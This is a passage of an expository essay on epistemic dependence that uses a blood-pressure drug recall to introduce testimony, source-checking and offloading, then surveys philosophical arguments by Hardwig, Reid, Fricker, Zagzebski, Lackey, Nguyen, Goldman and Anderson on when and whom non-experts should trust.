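# Leaving the checking to others: why people rely on trusted sources and how media shape whom they trust

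## What it means to leave checking to others

People take most of what they believe on the word of others. They can check for themselves whether milk has gone off, but most people can't check whether a vaccine works, whether a minister took a bribe or how old the earth is. They leave that checking to doctors, reporters, officials and friends, and lately also to online personalities and chatbots. Philosophers ask when this reliance is reasonable. Economists and psychologists study what makes people check or stop checking, and communication researchers study how newspapers, television and social platforms affect whom people trust. These fields use different words for much the same things, so it helps to define the terms with one everyday example.

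### From the reader to the laboratory

In early November 2026, American news outlets reported the recall of a blood pressure medicine. Suppose a patient who takes it learns of the recall from a friend's one-line post: "They've recalled your blood pressure pills."

The patient relies on the friend, and the friend relies on a news article. In *Thousands of blood pressure medication bottles recalled nationwide*, Compton (2026) reported for Fox Business that Macleods Pharma USA was recalling the tablets, citing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. The FDA's report gives the reason as "Failed Dissolution Specifications", meaning that the tablets did not dissolve as the standard requires. According to Daily Voice's *Blood Pressure Medicine Recalled After Failing Quality Tests, FDA Says* (2026), the agency gave no further details about the fault.

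The agency in turn relies a good deal on the company. FDA's *Drug recall information for consumers, health care professionals and industry* describes the agency's role as overseeing the company's recall strategy, grading the risk and judging whether the company has properly notified its customers. The company relies on a laboratory, quite possibly its own. Most recalls start when a manufacturer finds a problem in routine quality tests, according to MedShadow, a medicine-safety website. Harvard Health's *Drug recalls are common* notes that recalls can also follow FDA inspections or reports from patients and health professionals, and that the agency itself tests thousands of drugs a year.

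At the far end of the chain, a technician measured how a sample of tablets dissolved. The people who handled those measurements have evidence about the tablets, but everyone nearer to the patient has evidence only about other people. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argues more generally in *Epistemic Dependence* that a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, because people cannot establish that something is true just by citing one another.

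The message also loses detail as people pass it on. The FDA's report covered 3,744 bottles in two numbered lots and put the recall in Class II, the middle of three grades of risk. Daily Voice reprinted all of this, but the friend's post kept only the word "recalled". This matters because the FDA says that patients can generally keep taking a medicine under a Class II recall unless the company or the agency tells them otherwise, and that stopping can sometimes do more harm than the recalled tablets would. A patient who believes the post and throws the bottle away may therefore end up worse off, even though the post was true.

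The friend's wording makes a difference too. *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* reports experiments in which people found a statement less believable when the speaker marked it as second-hand ("Somebody told me ...") than when the speaker simply asserted it. They also held the speaker less accountable. A bare assertion like the friend's doesn't show how many people the news has passed through, which probably makes it somewhat more believable.

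Any link in the chain can fail. In January 2026 a forged WhatsApp image in India carried the logo of Medical Dialogues, a news site for health professionals, above the names and photographs of five brands of an iron injection that the national regulator had supposedly declared substandard. Srivastava (2026) explained on the site's behalf in *Fake Pharma Alert* that the regulator had published a real monthly list of failed samples and the site had reported it, but the report named no such brands, and findings of this kind apply to single batches. In February 2018 hundreds of thousands of Facebook users shared an article about a real but old recall of asthma inhalers. The fact-checking site Snopes looked at the FDA's and the manufacturer's websites and found that the recall had taken place in April 2017.

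### The basic terms

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for ordinary telling, not just for statements in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes how they disagree about its limits. C. A. J. Coady's definition requires, among other things, that the speaker have the competence, authority or credentials to state the matter truly. On that view, the friend, who knows nothing about tablets, might not be testifying. Elizabeth Fricker doesn't restrict the subject or the speaker's relation to it. Testimony here has her broad sense, which suits a world where anyone can post about anything. It means any statement, spoken or written, by which one person tells another that something is so. The friend's post, the article and the FDA's report are all testimony in this sense.

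Verification means examining the evidence for a claim, but research often uses the word more loosely. *Mapping verification behaviors in the post-truth era* (2024), a review of 52 articles, found neither a clear definition nor a standard measure of it. *Digital divide in information verification among young seniors* defines it as a structured process of assessing whether information is true, reliable and authentic, which includes judging the source as well as the claim. People interviewed for *How the General Public Navigates Health Misinformation on Social Media* likewise usually described looking into both the content of a health post and the background of whoever shared it.

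Laypeople can often check the source of a claim when they cannot check the claim itself. To verify that the tablets dissolve badly, the patient would need a laboratory. Checking the source means asking who makes the claim and how reliable they are. The patient might recall whether this friend tends to pass on rumours, or notice that the article names the FDA. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* describes the shift from checking claims to checking sources as a change of question, from "what is true" to "whom to believe".

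Whether a person is checking a claim or relying on someone else's word can depend on the exact claim. A patient who finds a medicine in the FDA's recall database has come about as close as an outsider can to verifying that the company recalled it, because a recall is an official act. But if the claim is that the tablets do not dissolve properly, which is a matter of chemistry, the same entry is only more testimony. When patients compare the lot number on the bottle with the one in the recall notice, as the FDA recommends, they see for themselves that the numbers match, but they rely on a list someone else made.

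Epistemic dependence ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge) is believing something on the strength of reasons that someone else has and the believer lacks. The term is Hardwig's. In the deep dependence he describes, the layperson has not done the inquiry, may never be able to do it, cannot judge the merits of the expert's evidence and perhaps cannot even understand it. All four may be true of the patient in the tablets example, whose own reasons concern the FDA and the friend. Hardwig argued that such a belief can still be rational.

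Deference goes further than dependence, because a person who defers adopts another's judgement in place of their own. Suppose the patient has taken tablets from the recalled lot for two months with good readings on a home monitor. A patient who defers sets those readings aside and accepts the agency's view. Another patient might treat the agency's word as a very strong reason but still weigh it together with the readings. Philosophers disagree about which is the right response to an authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "preemptive" for the view that an expert's word replaces a person's other reasons, and "non-preemptive" for the view that it is added to them.

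The term "offloading" comes from psychology. *Can you help me?* (Armitage and Redshaw, 2024) uses an established definition, in which a person offloads by changing a task so that it requires less mental processing. Setting a reminder does this, and so does tilting one's head to read a tilted word. People also offload onto other people, and the definition of "social offloading" quoted in the paper allows this reliance to be implicit. Here the task is verification, and offloading it means leaving it to another person, a group or a tool.

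A source cue is any sign of who is speaking that affects whether people believe a claim, such as a name, a party, an outlet's logo or a badge on an account. The logo copied onto the forged WhatsApp image was a source cue. *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media* (Cao, Hashim and Abdul Rahman, 2026) separates source cues from social cues such as likes and shares, which come from the audience. It classes follower counts as social cues, but they are treated here as source cues because they tell readers something about the speaker. Across the paper's 18 pooled experiments, with 14,188 participants, adding cues of either sort made posts seem more credible by about 0.3 of a standard deviation, a modest amount. That figure doesn't show whether the cues led people towards true posts or false ones, since a real logo and a stolen one would both raise it.

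### Believing, checking the source, asking someone else

The patient will rarely verify what the friend's post says. Instead, the patient can believe it without any check, check the source, or ask a third party.

Asking a third party is the plainest case of offloading. The patient phones a pharmacist, or types the name of the medicine into a search engine or a chatbot, and leaves the checking to them. In the Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*, people in many countries most often named news sources they trust, official sources and search engines as places to check. Hardwig pointed out that asking other physicians about a cardiologist refines one's reliance on experts but does not end it. Asking may still improve the patient's odds of being right, especially if the pharmacist gets the news by a different route than the friend did.

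Checking a source is also offloading, though this is less obvious because the patient does some thinking. That thinking is about the friend or the outlet, not the tablets. A patient who decides that Fox Business can be trusted to copy an FDA notice correctly still leaves everything about the tablets to the people further along the chain.

Belief without any check is harder to classify. One patient accepts the post because she assumes that somebody official must have confirmed a recall. She is offloading, because she implicitly leaves the checking to others. Another patient absorbs the claim while scrolling past and never asks whether anyone has confirmed it. She has not offloaded the checking, because the question of whether to check never came up. Both patients depend epistemically on the friend, and they look the same from the outside.

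People seem to combine these responses in a rough order. *Audiences' acts of authentication in the age of fake news* (2018) drew on written answers from 2,501 Singaporeans, who said they first used their own judgement of the source and the message, then turned to outside resources if they were still unsure. This order is self-reported, and it describes only what people do once they already have a doubt.

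### Why people do not check

Sometimes people cannot check for themselves. Patients don't have a dissolution laboratory at home, and some people lack the skill to find out whether a recall notice is real. In figures from INE, Spain's national statistics institute, 9.1% gave a lack of skills or knowledge as their reason for not checking doubtful information online, and 18.8% said they already knew that the information or its source was unreliable. The European Union averages, as Chronicle.lu reported them, were about 5% and 17%. The larger group in each case had judged the content or source from what they already knew and rejected the item.

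Sometimes a matter is too small to be worth the time it takes to check. If this is what holds people back, they should check more as the stakes rise. Interviewees in *How the General Public Navigates Health Misinformation on Social Media* said they look further when a health matter is serious, could affect them or would cost them money. But the experiment in *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior* found no significant increase in fact-checking when the bonus for each correct answer rose fivefold, to one dollar. This does not show that stakes never matter, because a one-dollar bonus is a poor substitute for a health risk and the fact-checks on offer returned only "True" or "False". It does suggest that effort and reward are not the whole explanation.

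Sometimes people do not think to check. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, argue that many people who share false news could tell it was false and would rather not share it, but are not thinking about accuracy at that moment. In their model, a person deciding whether to share a post has several concerns, such as whether it is true, funny or in line with their politics, and can attend to only some of them at a time. A concern that gets no attention has no effect on the decision, however much the person cares about it. They tested this in experiments where some participants saw a prompt, such as a request to rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline, before choosing what to share. Across twenty of these experiments, with 26,863 American participants, the prompts raised sharing discernment (how much more willing people are to share true items than false ones)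 by 72% relative to the control groups. Asking how funny a headline was had no such effect. These experiments measured what people said they would share, so they do not show whether the same inattention affects what people come to believe.

The three reasons call for different remedies, so researchers can tell them apart by testing which remedy works. A reminder won't help a person who lacks the means to check, but training or a better tool might. Someone who finds checking too much trouble should respond to higher stakes or an easier lookup, and someone who never thought of checking should respond to a reminder alone.

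Surveys are bad at detecting the last of these. The European Union's measure, as To Vima explains, counts people who came across something they considered untrue or doubtful and then checked it. In 2025 the average was 29.16% of those aged 16 to 74. The measure does not count people who never doubted anything as having failed to check. It also defines checking broadly. The Irish Examiner's *More of us doubting online information but many don't check its accuracy* reports that 80% of people in Ireland had doubts about something they saw online in 2025 and 76% of those checked it, but 93% of the checkers did so by looking at the validity of the sources and seeking out other trustworthy ones. Most of that is offloading, because it consists of checking sources and asking third parties.

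### Three questions and the evidence for them

The examples of the patient and the post raise three questions. Why do people leave checking to others, and which reason matters most? When is it reasonable to do so? And how do media change whom people rely on, when a partisan channel, a ranked feed or a chatbot replaces the friend or the newspaper?

No single method can answer all three questions. Philosophical argument can work out under what conditions it is reasonable to believe the friend or the FDA, but not how often those conditions hold. Formal models show what follows, sometimes unexpectedly, from assumptions about the effort of checking and the accuracy of others, but their results are only as good as those assumptions. Laboratory and online experiments can isolate a cause by randomly assigning who sees the logo or the reminder, though researchers usually choose the posts and participants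 have little at stake in their answers. Surveys can cover whole populations and record what people think they do, but the Reuters Institute warns that the answers may overstate how often and how thoroughly people check. Platform records show what people actually opened and shared, but researchers have to infer their beliefs and reasons. Field studies follow or alter real media use, so they come closest to the patient's situation, but each is limited to one place and period, and the effects may be too small or too brief to detect.

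## Arguments for believing what one has not checked

The patient who believes her recalled tablets dissolve badly relies on a friend's post, a news article and the name of a regulator. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, she must know about such sources before she can reasonably believe them, and about how far she should defer to them over her own judgement.

### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig starts by listing things he believes without having the evidence, for example that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much evidence and much of it is accessible only to people with long training.

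Suppose a chemist, A, has evidence for some claim p, meaning anything that counts towards establishing that p is true. The patient, B, has none, but she has good reasons to think the chemist has carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig argues that because B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, B has a good reason to believe p as well.

The thesis is easy to accept when B could have checked. Hardwig extends it to deep dependence, where B could not have done the inquiry and may not even understand A's evidence. He gives his own belief in relativity as an example. He never mastered first-year calculus, so he cannot read the books that support that belief.

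Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe what one has not checked. In a complex culture, people collectively know far more than any one of them could know alone. If only those who held the evidence could believe rationally, a very large share of everyone's beliefs would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society discovered more. Hardwig calls this paradoxical and rejects the standard.

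The paradox is a reason to reject a rule that condemns nearly all second-hand belief. But it does not help distinguish good second-hand beliefs from bad ones, and a determined sceptic could accept the paradox. Hardwig also argues that a person who tried to think independently about everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs, and so would do worse than someone who relied on people who knew more. He concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself".

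He means this strictly. A layperson may raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is any good, so the layperson may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to her. A patient who gets conflicting opinions from two doctors should not make her own diagnosis, even after reading up on the condition. If the best experts disagree, she should suspend belief or admit that her belief has no rational basis. She can still reasonably distrust an expert who, for instance, has a stake in the outcome or is protecting colleagues. Such doubts matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself.

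Scientists depend on others too. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 40 physicists and technicians spent roughly 60 person-years analysing a third of the data, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig leaves readers to decide whether people can know things "vicariously", without holding the evidence, or whether the knowledge belongs to the group and to no single member.

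### Whether an expert's word is evidence

Hardwig also claims that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows what he is talking about, not evidence for p. On this view, the case for a fault in the tablets is no stronger after the patient hears about the chemist's measurements than before. If a second chemist had contrary data, the first chemist's data would count against that data, but the patient's trust in the first chemist would not.

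Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, calls this the no-evidence thesis and argues that it leads Hardwig into paradox. Moretti explains the objection in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*. Experts rely on other experts, as the physics paper shows. If testimony is never evidence for what the speaker asserts, an expert who passes on a colleague's result has no evidence for it. But the patient was supposed to believe the expert because the expert has evidence, so in very many ordinary cases her reason would be false. Hardwig could restrict the thesis to experts who did the research themselves, but laypeople often cannot tell who did, and sometimes they can easily guess that the speaker did not. The FDA's recall notice is one such case, since the agency relies so much on the company's account.

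The trouble disappears if an expert's word counts as evidence for p, and Moretti uses probability theory to argue that it does. Let E be the fact that an expert has asserted p, and K the claim that the expert has strong evidence for p. E is evidence for p if learning E makes p more probable, that is, if Pr(p | E) > Pr(p). Learning E makes K more probable, and K makes p more probable, but this does not guarantee that E makes p more probable. A theorem by Shogenji, which Roche generalised, shows that it does if learning E does not lower the probability of p either for someone who already knows that K is true or for someone who already knows that K is false.

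Suppose the patient first thinks there is a 10% chance that the agency has strong evidence of a fault, and the announcement raises this to 90%. Whatever the agency announces, she thinks a fault is 95% likely if it has such evidence and 5% likely if it does not. The announcement then raises her probability of a fault from 14% (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) to 86% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05).

The condition would fail if the patient knew that a certain scientist speaks in public only when colleagues have found evidence against her, because the public statement itself would then be a reason for some doubt. Moretti also limits the argument to mathematics and the natural sciences, because a leading economist who predicts a fall in share prices may cause one.

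Hardwig could reply that he meant evidence for the community as a whole. He has a point in that sense, because the chemist's data don't get any stronger when the patient hears of them. Moretti answers that this makes the thesis less important and still leaves it in conflict with the rest of Hardwig's view. Worsnip writes in *Deference to Experts* that recent philosophers have moved away from the no-evidence claim because it depends on too narrow a notion of evidence.

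### Whether trust needs a reason

Hardwig's layperson has good reasons to think the expert competent. An older dispute concerns speakers about whom the hearer knows little or nothing. Reductionists, who follow the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, hold that testimony can justify a belief only through what the hearer has perceived, remembers and can infer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their principle Positive Reasons. On this principle, a hearer has justification for believing a speaker if and only if two conditions hold:

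- The hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons do not rest in the end on other testimony.
- The hearer has no undefeated "defeater", meaning a sign that the testimony is false or probably false which nothing else has cancelled.

Non-reductionists follow Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, and modern ones include C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge. They drop the first condition and keep the second. Under their principle, called Presumptive Right, a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if the hearer has no undefeated reason for doubt. Burge's version allows people to accept any assertion they understand unless they have stronger reasons not to. He argued that this principle has a basis independent of experience. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2018) raises three doubts about that claim.

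Reid compared testimony with perception. People rely on their eyes without first proving them reliable, and he thought nature has also disposed them to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. *T. Reid's argument* quotes him as saying that if this readiness to believe came from reasoning, it "must grow up and gather strength" along with reason. But he held that the tendency has no limits in children and that people learn to resist it as they grow up, as *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* explains.

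The two principles give different results for young children. A three-year-old believes what her parents say, and most people think she learns from them. But she has not lived long enough to confirm many of their reports, so reductionists seem forced to deny that her beliefs have any justification.

Non-reductionism has trouble with the anonymous blogger on an unfamiliar website. If the reader sees no sign of error, Presumptive Right allows belief, which looks gullible. Some non-reductionists add that hearers must stay alert for signs of falsehood, but this helps little with a fluent blog post that has no visible defect, and social platforms are full of such posts.

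The case of a stranger giving directions is less clear-cut. A traveller in a new country asks someone on the street for her hotel and is told that it is three blocks down the road. Believing this seems reasonable, and non-reductionists can easily explain why. Reductionists have to find positive reasons for the belief, although the traveller knows next to nothing about the stranger. The philosopher Kenyon argues on their behalf that the setting provides some. The traveller might reason, for example, that few people gain anything by misdirecting tourists. If reasons as slight as these are enough, reductionists and non-reductionists will agree about most everyday conversations between adults.

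Reductionists also disagree about what the positive reasons must show. Global reductionists require reasons to believe that testimony in general is reliable, and Coady objected that nobody could get these without relying on testimony. A hearer who checks Alice's word by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, must eventually return to an earlier speaker, which is circular, or keep finding new ones. The only alternative is to confirm a great many facts of history, medicine and biology in person, which nobody has time to do. Elizabeth Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, rejects any general presumption of trust, but in earlier work she also objected to the global view because testimony is too varied to be judged as a whole. The same friends may be reliable about their taste in music and unreliable about politics.

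Local reductionists ask only for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. If a friend says he has a new puppy, the hearer can visit and see it, and a few such visits give her first-hand evidence of his honesty about pets. This avoids the circle. The approach works least well where people depend most on others, as with the FDA, because most of what the patient knows about the agency's duties and record also reached her through testimony.

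Hybrid views combine the two principles. Fricker has defended a version in which adults need positive reasons and young children do not. In the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's version, the hearer needs only enough reason to make reliance not irrational, but the speaker must actually be reliable. This allows the traveller to rely on an honest stranger for slight reasons, but excludes the blogger. Critics reply that some hybrids face the old objections or new ones. More recently, Simion and Willard-Kyle have proposed that people may trust someone by default to do what a norm requires that person to do. A patient could then rely on an agency that has a duty to warn the public, without first studying its record.

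Some philosophers argue that consistency requires a general presumption of trust in other people. Richard Foley and Linda Zagzebski point out that people rely on their own faculties although they cannot show that these are reliable without using them. Since other people have much the same faculties, it would be inconsistent not to trust them too. Fricker denies that this follows, because people have to use their own minds but can choose whom to believe. By using their own minds, they learn from experience that some people are trustworthy about some things, and this gives them their grounds for trust.

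### How far to defer

Fricker distinguishes two degrees of deference. In weak deference, a person with no firm opinion on a topic accepts another's word, which is right when they have evidence that the speaker is an expert on it. In strong deference, a person gives up their own firm opinion, which is right when they have evidence that the speaker knows more than they do.

Zagzebski goes further and holds the preemptive view, on which an authority's word replaces the hearer's other reasons, though the hearer still has them. She compares this to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that he is in a hurry and that a ticket would be costly, but neither is part of his reason for stopping. A person may treat someone as an authority in this way if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing them than by working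 the matter out herself.

Her main argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a doctor would answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a patient 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 66 questions and disagree on 34. Of those 34, the doctor is right about 27 and the patient about 7. If the patient always adopts the doctor's answer, she gets 90 right. If she keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she gets 80. She can do better than the doctor only if she is right more than half the time when she rejects his answer.

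Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashed green 75% of the time. People predicted green about 75% of the time, which is right in 62.5% of cases if the guesses are unrelated to the flashes. Rats chose green every time and were right in 75% of cases.

Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, objects that this argument does not require anyone to replace their reasons. Someone who always gave the authority's word more weight than their own reasons would get the same 90 answers right. Someone who followed the authority except when its claim was highly doubtful could do even better, but recognising such claims would require the background knowledge that Zagzebski tells people to set aside.

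Zagzebski considers the outrageous case of a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She accepts that the prescription may show he is no authority, but says that his word replaces the patient's own reasons for as long as the patient thinks him the better guide. Lackey answers that the patient can find the prescription outrageous only by comparing it with what she already knows, and that this is weighing his word against her own reasons. Lackey also describes a churchgoer who takes his pastor as a moral authority and hears from him that women are morally inferior to men. On Zagzebski's view, the churchgoer may rationally believe this, however much evidence he has to the contrary. Members of a white supremacist group could likewise judge their own teachers reliable, because the group has shaped the beliefs they use to judge. People who later lose faith in an authority may also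 have gathered no other evidence, since they had no reason to look for any.

Lackey instead proposes treating experts as advisers, whose word is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. Her model is the expert witness, who testifies to jurors but does not dictate their verdict. She thinks advisers should be able to explain their advice. She imagines an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on the word of a competent colleague. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist could not answer any questions about it, so Lackey considers it improper for the oncologist to assert it flatly.

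Lackey adds that people can judge how clearly an adviser explains and how well they listen, even when they cannot tell which of two advisers is right. Those qualities are worth having, but they are a poor guide to the truth unless clear and attentive advisers also tend to be more accurate. How non-experts can recognise reliable experts is a separate problem.

Her objections to complete deference are convincing when a single authority says something absurd. Worsnip thinks they are weaker when there is a broad consensus of genuine experts, because true scientific findings can also sound absurd. He also notes that people tend to be overconfident, which is a reason to defer entirely. An ideal thinker might give their own assessment a very small weight beside the expert's, but real people would give it too much. This matters most where the layperson has no competence, as with raw climate data.

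The two views largely agree about the chemistry of the tablets, because the patient has almost no evidence of her own to weigh. They differ over her home blood pressure readings, which she can interpret to some extent. From two months of good readings she can learn a little about her own tablets and almost nothing about the rest of the lot, and Lackey would give the readings that much weight.

Experts have reason to defer less than laypeople do. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén argues that experts should still aim to think for themselves. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, disputes one of Dellsén's proofs but agrees that independence has value, because it brings in more critical viewpoints and makes a mistaken consensus less likely. For example, a patient's trust in the FDA is better founded if the agency's chemists do not trust the manufacturer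 as the patient trusts the agency.

### Trust as a habit of not asking

Zagzebski and Lackey both describe what people should do with an expert's word when they think about it, but often people do not think about it. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that one common kind of trust is an attitude of not questioning the information a source provides on some subject.

A person with this attitude tends to accept at once what the source provides, and to resist reopening the question of whether to accept it. Evidence can overcome this resistance, but it has to be stronger than what would normally count against a belief. A reader who trusts a newspaper in this sense does not wonder with each article whether the staff are lazy or financially biased. If she catches one error, she may question that article and still trust the paper.

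Nguyen distinguishes trust from reliance. A beginner halfway up a rock face relies completely on the rope but does not yet trust it, because they keep worrying about it. An experienced climber gives the rope no thought and can concentrate on the climb. Nguyen argues that people need this attitude because their minds are limited, which is close to Hardwig's starting point. Anyone who kept questioning every source, including their own memory, would have no attention left for anything else. Trust also makes people vulnerable, because they take on a source's conclusions without the reasoning behind them.

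The account also allows for people who neither trust nor distrust. They may go for a while without asking questions, but they do not resist when a reason to ask comes up. This helps distinguish the two patients who believed the friend's post without checking it. The one who scrolled past may have had nothing to prompt her to check, whereas someone who trusts the friend in Nguyen's sense would tend to dismiss a reminder.

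People can also doubt a source in general and still trust it in particular cases. Nguyen imagines a memory researcher who studies how often memory fails and still acts on her own memory of when her appointment is. In the same way, someone could sincerely tell a pollster that the media are unreliable and then accept the next headline without questioning it. Low trust reported in a survey therefore does not show that people check what they read.

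### What argument leaves open

Philosophical argument can show that it is sometimes rational to depend on others, unless almost everyone is irrational about almost everything. But good reasons for trust do not guarantee that the trust is well placed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pair of cases by Sanford Goldberg in which Wilma hears from Fred, whom she has long known to be reliable, that Barney has been at a conference all day. In the first case Fred knows this, while in the second he has made it up and it happens to be true. Wilma has the same reasons and takes the same care both times, but she seems to know where Barney was only in the first case.

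Wilma cannot tell which Fred she is listening to. Hardwig accepts that careful laypeople will sometimes believe impostors, and that even the best experts may be wrong. How often this happens depends on who is speaking, what they gain by it and how well their listeners notice when something is off. These are empirical questions, and philosophers who need answers turn to psychology, but they disagree about what the evidence shows. Michaelian and Shieber take it to show that people are poor at spotting false testimony, and use this as an objection to reductionism. Sperber and others draw the opposite conclusion from the evidence.

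## Arguments about whom a non-expert should trust

A listener may be unable to tell whether a speaker knows something or has made it up. Non-experts face a more obvious difficulty when two people who both seem to be experts contradict each other. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can ever have good reason to believe one of them rather than the other. A general right to believe what people say doesn't help her, because she cannot believe both. She also cannot settle the matter from her own knowledge, because Goldman assumes she has no opinions about the subject, or none she trusts, and has to decide before she could become an expert.

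Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds a large body of true beliefs about a field and has the skill to answer new questions in it. A person can have a reputation for expertise without either, so a non-expert has to judge from outward signs. Goldman discusses five: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests, and their past success.

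Climate change is a good test case for these arguments. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) investigated whether the earth is warming mainly because of human activity as a lay reader might, using a Google search, Wikipedia and the links she found there.

### Five kinds of evidence

Most of what experts say to each other is "esoteric" in Goldman's sense, meaning that a novice cannot assess whether it is true. But a novice can notice whether experts answer each other's arguments, and Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the novice has some reason to credit the first with more expertise. Anderson found this pattern in the climate dispute over a reconstruction of northern temperatures for the past thousand years, whose statistics few laypeople could check. After critics attacked the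 reconstruction in 2003, the US National Academy of Sciences investigated, found errors and confirmed its substance. One of the original scientists published corrected work, and other teams reached similar results by other methods. Opponents went on alleging fraud in the 1998 paper as if none of this had happened. Goldman warns, however, that a quick and fluent reply is weak evidence of expertise, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce one without knowing more.

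The agreement of other experts is easier to look up. Anderson cites a survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of the papers endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, 25% took no position and none rejected it. In another survey, 97% of the climatologists who actively publish on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. Goldman warns that additional experts who agree add evidence only if they would sometimes have noticed a mistake. A guru's thousand blind followers add no evidence for the guru's opinion. He thinks novices can often presume some independence among scientists, who have reason to criticise one another, but he would not let a narrow majority decide a question.

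The Oregon Petition, which rejected the climate consensus, claimed 31,072 signers by 2008. To judge such a list, a novice needs appraisals of the signers, such as their degrees and professional posts. Only 3,697 claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences, and about 1,400 claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* took a random sample of 30 signers who claimed such doctorates and found one active climate researcher and six people who said they would no longer sign. Goldman points out that a credential is itself a form of agreement, because the people who award it are satisfied that the candidate knows what they consider fundamental. A credential is therefore no more reliable than the field that awards it.

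Information about interests is often the easiest for a novice to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. In it, 38% of the analyses with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for. Some of the gap may reflect which drugs companies choose to have analysed, but it is large enough to justify asking who paid. In the climate dispute, the third site that Google listed was hostile to the consensus and disclosed funding from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that promotes business interests. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to see. Goldman notes that researchers may exaggerate their evidence to win grants, and a novice who hears this claim about climate scientists has no simple way to test it.

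Goldman thinks that past success may be the best evidence of whom to trust. In 2001, ordinary people could not have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Someone whose predictions of this kind repeatedly turn out to be right must have some special knowledge. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work. If these people train others, the novice has some reason to trust the trainees as well. Climate forecasts are harder to use in this way because they take decades to test and non-experts cannot measure the earth's average temperature themselves. Anderson's case for trusting climate scientists does not rely on their forecasts.

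In the climate dispute, a layperson can therefore learn most from agreement and credentials, and can use interests to discount some sources. Someone choosing between two mechanics can probably learn more from their past repairs, which are easy to ask about, than from credentials or agreement, since no survey of mechanics covers a particular car's fault. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed" because novices often have little access to any of this evidence. Jurors, for example, cannot research the records of the expert witnesses they hear.

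### Anderson's criteria and how to game them

Anderson is more optimistic. She argues that a person with a high-school education and access to the Web can usually judge whom to believe on a scientific question by assessing three things about a speaker:

- **Expertise.** Anderson ranks people on eight levels, from laypeople to leaders of the field. Their word should gain weight most steeply from the point where they regularly publish peer-reviewed research in the field.
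- **Honesty.** Warning signs include conflicts of interest, faked data, quotations out of context and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.
- **Responsibility to other inquirers.** Warning signs include refusing to share data without good reason, taking ideas to the press before experts have seen them, and repeating a claim after others have refuted it.

She illustrates the last of these with an imagined exchange about evolution. A denier claims that no fossils show a transition between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from four-legged land animals to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A reader who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier has not answered the palaeontologist.

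Laypeople should then ask whether the trustworthy experts agree, which they can learn from reviews of the literature, surveys of experts and reports by scientific academies. Anderson advises suspending judgement until there is a consensus and then accepting it, even if a handful of scientists dissent.

Anderson's search shows that in 2011 a professional philosopher who knew what to look for could easily find the information. It is weaker evidence about ordinary readers, and Anderson thinks many of them are not inclined to look. She cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who thought most scientists believed in global warming fell from 65% in 2006 to 50% in 2010. She blames misleading media reports, the separation of people with different politics, and people's tendency to recognise someone as an expert when that person's conclusions suit their own values.

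People can also game the criteria. Anderson says that if the denier had answered that two of the whale ancestors were reptiles, the answer would have been false but would have had the form of a rational response. A lay reader could not fault it by her test, so a speaker who wants to mislead needs only to learn the form. The Oregon Petition came with a report laid out to look like an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with a fake volume number and publication date. Levy (2023) argues in *It's Our Epistemic Environment, not Our Attitude Toward Truth, that Matters* that people who benefit when others hold false beliefs widely mimic credentials, consensus and track records.

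Readers can also misuse the criteria by looking for the oil money behind one side or the research grants behind the other and stopping when they find what they want. The test of consensus holds up better than the rest. Anderson found 32 national science academies that endorsed the theory of global warming. Faking 32 such endorsements would be much harder than faking one journal article, though a partisan can still call all the academies corrupt.

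### Trusting one's own side

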